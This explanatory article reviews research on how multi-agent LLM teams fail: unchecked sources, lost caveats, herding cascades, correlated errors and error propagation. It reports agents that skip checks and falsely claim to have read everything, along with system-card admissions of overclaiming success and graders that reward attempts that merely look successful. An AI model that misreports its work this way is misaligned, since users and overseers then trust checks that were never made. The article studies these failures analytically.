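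The eight proprietary models could fit all the files in their context windows. The smallest collection, the code of a billing service, was 17,381 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest window. But in one run Fable 5 opened only 41 of the service's 100 files and reported that it had read "the full service source". It found none of the four security flaws that the researchers had planted.

Across all the runs, agents reported a planted flaw 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not tell the user that it had not.

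Smyth and colleagues suggest effort as one explanation. As a task grows more tedious, finishing it takes more effort, while claiming to have finished still takes little. They did not vary how much effort reading took, so this remains an inference. It fits the sixteen-log test by Wu and colleagues, where models skipped logs when there were more logs to read but not when there were only more teammates.

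A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues gives some indirect support to the idea that the amount of reading is the obstacle. They required some agents to share the review with subagents and told others to do everything themselves, with 600 runs in each group. Agents that had to delegate left 195 reviews incomplete, compared with 342 for those working alone, and reported 69.6% of the planted flaws, compared with 49.9%. Each agent had less to read when the work was shared, but the instruction to delegate "substantive portions" of it may also have made the agents plan a more complete review.

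Smyth and colleagues also observed a failure that is harder to explain by the effort of opening files. When a model received only one proof, which contained a faulty step, it sometimes approved the proof and described the step in its correct form, even though it had the whole text. They suspect that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the text. Making sources easier to open would not fix this kind of failure.

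Developers have reported similar behavior in system cards, the documents they publish on a new model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The writing agent in the trial example does something close to this when it copies a rate from the digest. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. The quoted passages don't explain why the models behave this way.

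If an agent claims to have made a check that it skipped, it can do more harm than if it openly skips the check, because whoever reads the result next has less reason to check it. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the failure began with a fabrication, a category that includes reporting checks that were never made. They do not say how many of the 25 involved such false reports.

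### How training could discourage checks

Training could also teach a model to skip checks to save effort, even if the deployed agent has plenty of tokens. If grading is based only on the final report, a model that falsely claims to have done the work can earn the same reward as one that did it, and making the claim is quicker. Smyth and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They did not test whether the same pressure caused the unfinished reviews.

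A limit on length can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had no term for length, but each attempt had a cap of 8,192 tokens. Attempts that reached the cap almost always ended without a usable answer and scored zero, so shorter attempts were more likely to score above zero.

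In the longest run with a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and total tokens fell from 6,435 to 3,694. The matching run, which rewarded only exact answers, ended at 6.2 calls and 6,031 tokens, near where it had started. Jayadas and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, which made an imperfect answer worth more than an unfinished attempt. Under the exact-answer reward, a wrong answer and an unfinished attempt both scored zero, so there was less to gain from finishing early.

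The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers did not train with different caps or rule out that the model already tended to use few searches. The tool calls were also searches for new information by a single small model, so an effect on source checks is a further inference. A cap might discourage checks even more than searches, because a search helps the model produce an answer, while checking a correct entry adds length without changing the answer.

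Despite the shorter attempts, the model's average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 9.2% to 35.2% in the same partial-credit run. But in seven of the nine training runs, saved versions of the model that made more tool calls tended to score higher, so some of the searches that training removed may have been useful.

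## What is lost when a finding is written into a shared record?

An agent with little time to check entries needs to know which ones are doubtful. Words such as "unconfirmed" or "assuming" mark them, but agents often drop these words when they shorten a finding for a digest or a memory store. The claim then seems more certain than the evidence supports, and a later reader cannot tell whether someone measured it or guessed.

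### The trial result after one summary

Suppose the agents in the trial example had written fuller notes. The reading agent's note is "1,240 patients enrolled, read from a blurred flow chart on page 3. Not compared with the text." The calculating agent adds "Complication rate 5.0% (62 / 1,240), assuming every enrolled patient was treated." The summarising agent then writes one sentence for the digest:

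"The trial enrolled 1,240 patients, and 5.0% had the complication."

This sentence agrees with both notes, so comparing it with them would reveal no error. But the writing agent now sees two plain facts, without the words that might have made it look further:

| Words left out | What they could have prompted | What the agent would have found |
|---|---|---|
| "read from a blurred flow chart", "Not compared with the text" | Looking for the enrolment figure in the paper's text | 1,024 patients, not 1,240 |
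| "on page 3" | Opening one page instead of searching the paper | The chart that the reading agent misread |
| "62 / 1,240" | Asking where the two numbers came from | A rate that depends on the doubtful count |
| "assuming every enrolled patient was treated" | Looking up how many received the treatment | 984, if 40 patients never did |

### How often doubts disappear

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how often models drop the warning that a claim is unverified when they rewrite a note. The original notes claimed that someone had authorized an action, such as resetting a password, and marked the claim as unverified. Hu audited 60 summaries and 250 notes that models had compressed for storage in memory. Two stronger models, which were not told which model had written each note, judged whether a reader would still see that the claim was unverified.

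The summarisers lost the meaning of the mark in 10 to 13% of outputs, depending on the judge. Almost all of these losses came from the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The memory compressors lost it far more often, from 36% of notes for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same Llama model lost it in none of its 12 outputs as a summariser. The two tests were not matched, but the difference suggests that the kind of rewriting matters as well as the model's ability.

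All the audited writers were small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current large models. The claims were also about permission rather than research findings. Other models judged the proposed actions, and the ones that had respected the mark approved risky actions much more often once it was gone.

A caveat can also be kept but placed where a reader could easily miss that it undermines the claim before it. One output contained the claim that an action "is authorized and within policy" and then ended with "Verification not available."

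Commercial memory software can cause the same loss. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that extract facts from conversations. In every trial, both turned a hedged remark about a user's promotion into a flat statement of that user's access rights, while a store that kept each message word for word never did.

Kwon also tested how five models responded to the wording. When their memory contained the false statement "Alice's clearance is admin", they granted every request that the statement would have justified. When their memory contained a statement that Alice was "probably" an admin, two models granted none of these requests and the other three granted at most half as many. Adding only that "a user states" the claim made little difference to four of the five models. The models could only grant, deny or escalate a request, so the test does not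 show whether the word "probably" would have led them to check the claim.

How much a team loses depends on what it records. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that compares a stored memory with its source text and flags losses such as a missing "if" or a conclusion without its inputs. These losses occurred mostly in hearsay from conversations and rarely in business email. A team that copies figures from carefully written documents may have few hedges to lose, but it can still lose the inputs to a calculation.

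When a summary must be very short, models seem to cut qualifiers before facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, gave three models short exchanges containing the facts needed for a task and qualifiers limiting how those facts could be used. In summaries of at most 25 words, the models dropped 25 to 39% of the qualifiers entirely but none of the facts, even though the original exchanges averaged only 29 words. Most of the qualifiers concerned privacy, though 14 of the 72 were hedges such as "not confirmed". The researchers suspected that models treated the qualifiers as background, but labelling them as instructions did not reliably preserve them, and the reason for the loss remains unclear.

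### Plans that look like facts

Summaries can also include material that no agent observed. When an agent's history grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. The summarizing model has to work these out itself, and it puts them in the same document as the results of tool calls.

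Min and Chen then examined 26,881 entries from summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna. They counted an entry as unsupported if its content came from neither the environment's outputs nor the previous summary. By this definition, 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, were unsupported, compared with 67.7% of open to-dos. Both figures are upper bounds because the automatic judge was strict.

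A plan doesn't need a source in the way a measurement does, but an agent can go wrong by treating a plan as already established. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary contained a to-do to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend had not asked for.

In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in a summary. In 25 of those 29, the environment's outputs either did not support the entry or contradicted it. The runs covered only ten task scenarios, and each agent was reading a summary of its own work. A teammate reading the same entry would know even less about where it came from.

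### Conflicts lost between workers and lead

An agent can detect some errors only by comparing two findings, and a summary can leave out one of those findings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicts between numbers in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, two documents might give different revenue figures for the same company and year. The agents had to write a report on any problems they found. Zhang and colleagues ran each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) twice on every task, with similar spending for each arrangement.

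In one arrangement, a single agent read the documents and wrote the report. In another, a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and could not read them itself. Delegation raised the share of conflicts for which the agents retrieved both claims, from 50.2% to 68.7%, but lowered the share that the final report identified, from 16.2% to 13.2%.

The workers retrieved 301 pairs of conflicting claims but reported both claims to the lead for only 106 of them, or 35.2%. The lead could not notice a conflict when it had received only one of the two claims.

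The result depended heavily on whether one worker had read both claims. The table compares delegation with a single agent on the same conflicts:

| Who had read the two claims under delegation | Conflicts detected with delegation | Conflicts detected by a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| One worker had read both | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers had read them | 10.0% | 18.9% |

A worker that sees both figures can notice and report that they disagree, but if it sees only one, it has little reason to include an ordinary number in its summary. In the trial example, suppose a second worker reads the trial's registration to find the definition of a complication. The registration also gives the correct enrolment of 1,024, but the worker reports only the definition. The lead then has only the first worker's figure of 1,240, even though the second worker has read the number that would expose the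 mistake.

Even when both conflicting claims were reported, the lead did not always identify the conflict. It identified 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker had reported both claims, but only 6 of 35 when the claims came from different workers. A worker that reported both claims may already have pointed out the conflict, whereas the lead had to find conflicts between separate reports itself.

Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each GPT model but rose by 2.1 for Haiku. The comparison between split and unsplit pairs was not randomized, so the pairs that one worker read may have been easier to connect. The single agent also did somewhat better on those pairs, but that small difference does not explain why delegation helped in one group and hurt in the other.

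Delegation itself may not be the problem. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents required to use subagents reported more planted flaws than agents working alone, perhaps because one subagent could often recognize a flaw without help. Zhang and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which delegation was optional, the lead could read the documents, and workers' assignments could overlap. Agents in this arrangement detected 24.2% of conflicts, the highest rate of the three arrangements. The GPT models used workers in fewer than half of these runs and got little evidence from them, so their gains are a poor test of delegation. Haiku used workers every time, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% alone to 30.1%.

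### What a short entry can keep

Some compression is unavoidable because a model's context window is finite. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems often compress their context well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there.

Compression often does little harm when an agent can reopen what it has left out. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how early agents compressed their context during long programming and research tasks. The timing made no clear difference to scores for two models with context windows of about a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute this to the agents' progress being saved in files, which they could read again.

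Instructions that existed only in the context were more likely to be lost. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the prompt for writing summaries included an instruction to keep constraints. Each new summary was based on the previous one, so once a rule was omitted, later summaries could not restore it.

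The paper in the trial example is like a saved file, so the digest doesn't need to repeat it. The reading agent's doubt about the blurred chart is more like one of those rules, because it appears only in the agent's note. If a memory compressor replaces that note, the doubt is lost. If the note stays on the board, another agent could still find it, but nothing in the digest would lead it to look. Keeping the original may not be enough, since Salle and colleagues found that saving the full history to a file before each compression did not improve scores.

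The details that would prompt a check take little space. The digest could have given the rate as "5.0% (62/1,240; count unchecked, p. 3; assumes all treated)". At 20 tokens per entry, such details would add 10,000 tokens across 500 entries, or 1% of a million-token window. If the page number reduces a check from 1,000 tokens to 40, as in the earlier example, a single check saves more tokens than the page number adds to the entry.

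An agent could make room in the record by removing unsupported plans. When Min and Chen did this automatically, the agents solved more tasks in all three attempts without using more tokens. But such a filter could also remove a caveat like "not compared with the text", because that too is an agent's own remark rather than something a tool returned.

How an agent writes down a doubt affects whether the doubt survives compression. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had two Claude models compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. A doubt survived about 15 percentage points more often in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", than in brackets after the claim. This is one reason to give entries structured status fields. Making the bracketed version longer did not help. Even with the labelled version, Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt only 30% of the time. The labelled form also worked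 poorly for some claims whose sources disagreed, because it had only one field for the source.

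## When several agents agree, how much has been confirmed?

A reader can reasonably take a claim as confirmed when several agents reached it separately, because agents working separately rarely make the same mistake. Matching entries are much weaker evidence if the agents copied each other, relied on one source or run on models prone to the same mistakes. All of these cases can look alike in a shared record.

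### Three entries with the same number

In the trial example, the reading agent misread the enrolment as 1,240. Suppose the summarising agent copies that number into its digest, and a planning agent copies it from the digest into an outline. The board now has three entries with 1,240 patients, but only one agent has opened the paper. The two copies would match the reading agent's note whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence that the number is correct.

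A second agent that opens the paper does add evidence. How much it adds depends on whether the two agents tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If both have the same error rate p, it becomes

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always wrong together. The table applies the formula to notes that are wrong 5% of the time, assuming that two wrong readings always give the same number:

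| How the second agent got its number | ρ | Both wrong | Chance of error when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the first agent's note | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Read the same blurred chart and repeated half of the misreadings | 0.47 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Read the paper with independent errors | 0 | 0.25% | 0.3% |

Even the last row covers only misreadings, because any number of careful readers will agree on a misprint.

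### How a chain of agents settles on a wrong answer

Agents can also waste independent evidence they do have. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled people who choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

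Suppose agents take turns recording on a board whether a drug works, and each agent's signal is right 70% of the time. The first agent follows its signal. The second can work out that signal from the first entry. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. The first two entries are therefore

- both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 59.5%
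- both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 19.5%
- different with probability 21%

If the first two entries match, the third agent should copy them whatever its own signal. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, even when the third agent's signal opposes their answer, that answer is still right with probability (0.7 + 1)/3, or 57%. Because the third agent copies either way, its entry gives no information about its signal. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position and copies too, as does every agent after it, a pattern called an information cascade.

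If the first two entries differ, their signals cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is 0.21^5, or 0.04%. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is

19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5) = 24.7%

Adding more agents does not reduce this figure. An agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so even a chain of a thousand agents is only about five percentage points more accurate.

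Now suppose eleven agents record their answers before seeing anyone else's, and the team takes the majority. The majority is wrong if at least six agents are wrong. If C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick which k agents are wrong, the probability is

Sum from k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(11−k) = 7.8%

Just three independent agents would have a wrong majority 21.6% of the time, which is still better than a chain of any length.

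In the model, both answers are equally likely at the start, and the signals are independent and equally accurate. The agents know how accurate the signals are, reason correctly and cannot look for more evidence. Language models may not behave this way. If every later agent copied the first entry, the chain would be wrong 30% of the time. If agents gave extra weight to their own signals, cascades would start later and more of the evidence would reach the board.

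The agents get stuck because the board contains only their conclusions. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) compare this with a case where everyone can also see the earlier signals. In that case, evidence keeps accumulating and the agents eventually settle on the right answer. This is a reason for a team with a shared record to post the evidence along with the conclusion.

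A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on only a few agents' signals. In the Ohio State example, a new public signal contradicts a cascade that a hundred agents have followed. If the next agent's own signal also contradicts the cascade, that agent should switch. One new source check could therefore outweigh a hundred matching entries, provided readers realise how little evidence the entries contain.

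### Language models that see each other's answers

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow each other in this way. Agents recommended songs from a list of 48 new songs, judging them by their titles and lyrics. Each population of agents ran on one of 13 models. In some populations, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had already received, while agents in control populations saw no counts.

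When agents could see the counts, separate populations of the same model ended up with different favorites. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal in the control population did, for all 13 models. In the earlier human experiment that this one imitated, choices moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no consistent correction, although more capable models followed the crowd less. Choosing a favorite song has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show how often a team would settle on a wrong one.

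Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used many questions that do have correct answers. Three copies of a small open-weight model answered separately, then read each other's responses and revised their own over several rounds. In a control condition, the copies revised their answers without seeing the others'. The researchers converted the correlation between the copies' results into a number of effective voters:

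effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

This gives 3 if the copies are right and wrong independently, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each copy reconsidered alone.

After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two models, with no clear change for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the copies revised their answers alone. Someone who saw only the final answers would therefore have less reason to trust a unanimous one after a debate.

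An agent's written reasoning may not be evidence that it reconsidered the question. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' responses and made them answer immediately. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49 to 65% had already settled on the new one, compared with 13 to 35% in the control condition. An agent may therefore have decided to agree before it wrote the argument attached to a matching entry. All three models tested had about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

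### Auditors that existed only in the prompt

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested three larger models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log messages. The prompt always began with a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess. The researchers ran 22,500 trials, using texts from three benchmarks as background.

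In some trials, the prompt also claimed that named AI models would audit the answer. If it named two or more auditors, it added that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong code. The table shows how accuracy changed between trials with no auditors and trials with two:

| Model | GAIA background | SWE-bench background | Multi-Challenge background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 52% → 50% |
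| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% → 59% | 100% → 83% | 87% → 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% → 43% | 100% → 23% | 98% → 9% |

With two claimed auditors, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong code in 46 to 74% of trials, depending on the background, and Gemini did so in 17 to 28%. Claude adopted it once in 7,500 trials across all conditions. The auditors did not cause Claude's low accuracy on the third background, since it was just as low without them.

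The claim of agreement seems to have caused most of the effect. When the prompt named one auditor and mentioned no agreement, accuracy moved by at most four points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background. The exception was GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, which fell to 25%, mostly without adopting the wrong code. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the prompt named more auditors. In most combinations where it fell, it was lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with five.

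GPT-5.4 sometimes seems to have worked out the right code and then reported the wrong one. In one SWE-bench condition, it answered correctly in only 21% of trials, but its written reasoning scored an average of 3.55 out of 5. Another model assigned these scores based on how many of the three linking facts the reasoning cited. Even if all the correct trials had scored 5, the incorrect ones would have averaged about 3.2. This means many of the incorrect trials contained at least part of the derivation. But citing the facts is not the same as completing the derivation, so the score cannot show how often GPT-5.4 abandoned a right answer.

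In all of these trials, a few sentences in the prompt simulated the peers and their agreement, and no actual auditors took part. A model might treat those sentences as information from its operator rather than as a teammate's opinion. Real discussion can have a weaker effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on herding but replaced a stated tally of peers' choices with a round-table discussion between agents, and herding decreased or, in some set-ups, disappeared.

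The Waterloo result may apply more directly to a harness that adds a line such as "approved by three reviewers" to an agent's context. The agent then sees text much like that in the experiment, and cannot tell from it whether the reviewers opened the work they approved.

### Errors shared by copies of a model

Agents running on the same model can make the same mistake without communicating. Anthropic describes agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would differ. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents should vary more when their contexts contain different material.

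Shared errors limit the benefit of adding agents. The formula for effective voters extends to n agents as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the agents' correctness has a correlation ρ of 0.3, eleven agents count as 2.75 independent ones, and a thousand count as 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of a vote. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 models and predicted committee performance more accurately when they allowed for shared errors than when they assumed independence.

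Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

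Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models from the same family with pairs from different families. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to detect whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. A lower correlation may not help much because, as the formula shows, the number of shared errors also depends on how often each model is wrong. A second model that is different but less accurate may catch no more errors than a copy of the first.

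The same evidence can also mislead different models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how to settle prediction markets. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the documents they retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

Unanimous agreement can be unreliable when agents share evidence. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated this effect for a hypothetical vote of nine agents. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases all nine receive flawed evidence, and each is then wrong 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the agents never received flawed evidence and erred independently, only about one in 262,000 would be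 wrong.

### When to believe a lone report

Agreement between agents can mislead, but two experiments in Anthropic's August 2026 report on multi-agent systems suggest that telling agents to be more suspicious of each other would fix some errors and cause others.

In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, which partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not told that a scout might be unreliable. It could identify the liar by noticing whose reports other scouts contradicted. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The weaker models would have done better here if they had been more suspicious of the reports.

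The other experiment used "hidden profile" tasks, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts every member knew favored the worse option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of other models in 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. For a group to succeed, a member had to mention its private fact and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. More suspicion of reports from only one agent would make success harder. The scores don't show how often a group rejected a fact and how often its holder never mentioned it.

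No single level of trust works in both cases, because both can involve one report against several. Rejecting any report that two others contradict would expose the lying scout, but it could also discard a decisive fact that only one member knew. The right response depends on whether the other agents have observed what the report describes. Two scouts who have seen the same road have evidence against the liar, but three group members who prefer the other option have no evidence against a private fact they have never seen.

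Counting the same evidence more than once makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the facts known to everyone make option A twice as likely as option B to be the better one, and one member's private fact favors B by five to one. Together, these give odds of 2 to 5 for A against B, so B has a 71% chance of being better. If the group treats the other three members' support for A as three separate findings, it gets odds of 2 × 2 × 2 to 5, or 8 to 5, and picks A. To avoid the error, the group has to count the shared facts only once, but it doesn't have to change how much it trusts anyone.

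Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can be good at both spotting a liar and using a lone fact. But general suspicion can hurt performance. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents prepare soup in a video game, sometimes with one member secretly told to disrupt the work. Telling the others to identify who was causing problems helped against the saboteur that was hardest to detect, but it reduced performance by 37.5% when there was no saboteur.

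On a shared board, an agent can avoid both mistakes by tracing entries back to their sources. Suppose three entries give the trial's enrolment as 1,240, and a fourth gives 1,024, taken from the trial's registration. A majority vote would wrongly keep 1,240. By tracing the entries, the agent would find that the first three all come from one reading of a blurred chart. With one reading of the chart against one reading of the registration, the agent has good reason to reopen the paper, where the text gives 1,024.

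## How does an unchecked error spread through a team's work?

How far a wrong entry spreads depends on how later agents use it. Errors can fade when each agent revises the whole answer. When each agent builds on the previous one's output, an error can take new forms that are harder to recognise. A shared record can spread an error especially widely, because every agent that reads the entry may pick it up. Correcting the entry later doesn't correct the work already based on it.

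### From a wrong figure to an approved report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated ratios and changes, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output.

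In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, when the true figure would have given a fall of about 4%. The writer then attributes the incorrect rise to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer, which has no filings to consult, approves the analysis.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors by changing figures in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, judging only whether claims looked plausible, flagged 72.0% of the errors in that output but 50.9% in the reviewer's output. Both percentages are out of all 346 errors, so part of the drop may come from errors that were no longer in the text rather than errors that had become harder to spot.

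### How errors accumulate

A simple model shows how errors build up when each step of a task uses the previous step's result. Let x be the share of results that are wrong. At the next step these all stay wrong, and a share e of the correct ones go wrong too. A check then repairs a share d of all the wrong results, which leaves

x′ = (1 − d)(x + (1 − x)e)

If the team starts with no errors and e is 5%, the share of wrong results grows like this:

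| Errors removed by each check (d) | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 23% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With checks, the share of wrong results levels off once the checks remove errors as fast as the agents add them. If the team used the 50% check only once, after the tenth step, 20% of the results would still be wrong.

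The model assumes that each step uses one earlier result, that a wrong input always gives a wrong output, and that checks never spoil correct work. It also assumes that e and d stay constant and that every check has a fresh chance of catching every error.

That last assumption often fails when the worker and the checker run on the same model. Suppose the checks always catch half of the new errors and always miss the other half, because the worker and the checker share a blind spot. The missed errors build up at 2.5% per step. After ten steps, 22% of the results are wrong instead of 4.8%, and the share keeps rising.

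Errors that cluster in difficult tasks have the opposite effect. If a tenth of the tasks have a 50% error rate at each step and the rest have none, the average is still 5%. But after ten steps without checks, only 10% of the results are wrong, because the same tasks keep failing.

A step can also use several earlier results. If an agent writes a digest of ten unchecked entries, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the digest has about a 40% chance of including at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.95^10). This is the same as the chance of at least one error in a chain of ten steps, each with an independent 5% error rate.

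Agents sometimes remove errors incidentally. In a second test by Singh and Pawar, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92% of the planted errors were still present after the analyst's step, 66% after the writer's and 61% in the final report. They counted 27% of the errors as corrected. The writer may have left out others because its account was limited to 300 to 500 words.

Losing 39% of the errors over three handoffs equals losing about 15% at each one. With that value for d and a 5% error rate, the share of wrong results would level off at 22% even without deliberate checks. However, leaving out a wrong figure may deprive the reader of a number they need, so it is not really a repair.

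When Singh and Pawar added an automatic check after every handoff, only 16.2% of the errors survived. The check compared figures with reference values, which a team may not have in practice. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, but that check could only flag errors, so the comparison does not show how well a final check that could also correct them would work.

### Errors that fade

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors decreased along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. They scored the answers for unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

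In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers tracked claims from one agent to the next and classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved errors, 7.3% as amplified errors and 11.4% as deleted. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents seem to have removed some correct material as well.

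Differences between the models probably explain part of the improvement. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama-3-70B always went third in the main test. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ended with scores of 0.263 and 0.271 when Llama was last, and 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 was last. GPT-5.3's scores in last place were still lower, and therefore better, than the roughly 0.42 it scored in first place, so it may have benefited from the earlier answers.

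These agents had an advantage over those in the financial chain. Each answered the same general-knowledge question and could correct a claim using what its model had learned in training. An analyst given a figure from an obscure filing, or an agent reading the patient count in the trial example, cannot recall the right number and has to open the source to correct an error.

### How the structure of the team matters

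In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one error, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, in teams built with six common frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even though some of the teams had reviewers. The error spread step by step when agents worked in a chain, and reached almost all of them within three rounds when they could all see each other's messages.

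In teams organised around a central agent, an error spread much further when it started in that agent than when it started in a worker. An error planted in the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks of this kind. When the researchers planted it in a worker instead, the infection rates were 10% and 16%.

These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because the researchers put the notice in the agent's system instructions, which models normally follow. In a later test, they sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and it usually did not reach the final product.

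Xie and colleagues also fitted a model in which each exposure to an error gives an agent another chance to adopt it. If that chance is β, an agent that sees the error from k teammates adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where everyone communicated, the fitted β was 0.37, which implies a 37% chance of adopting the error after one exposure and a 75% chance after three. Agents that adopted the error rarely abandoned it, with a fitted rate of at most 2.5% per round.

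More connections can also help a team, because correct information has more ways to reach the agents. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers deliberately introduced faults. When the researchers disrupted messages, teams with a flat structure kept 53% task success, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. In the flat teams, the evidence could still get through by other routes.

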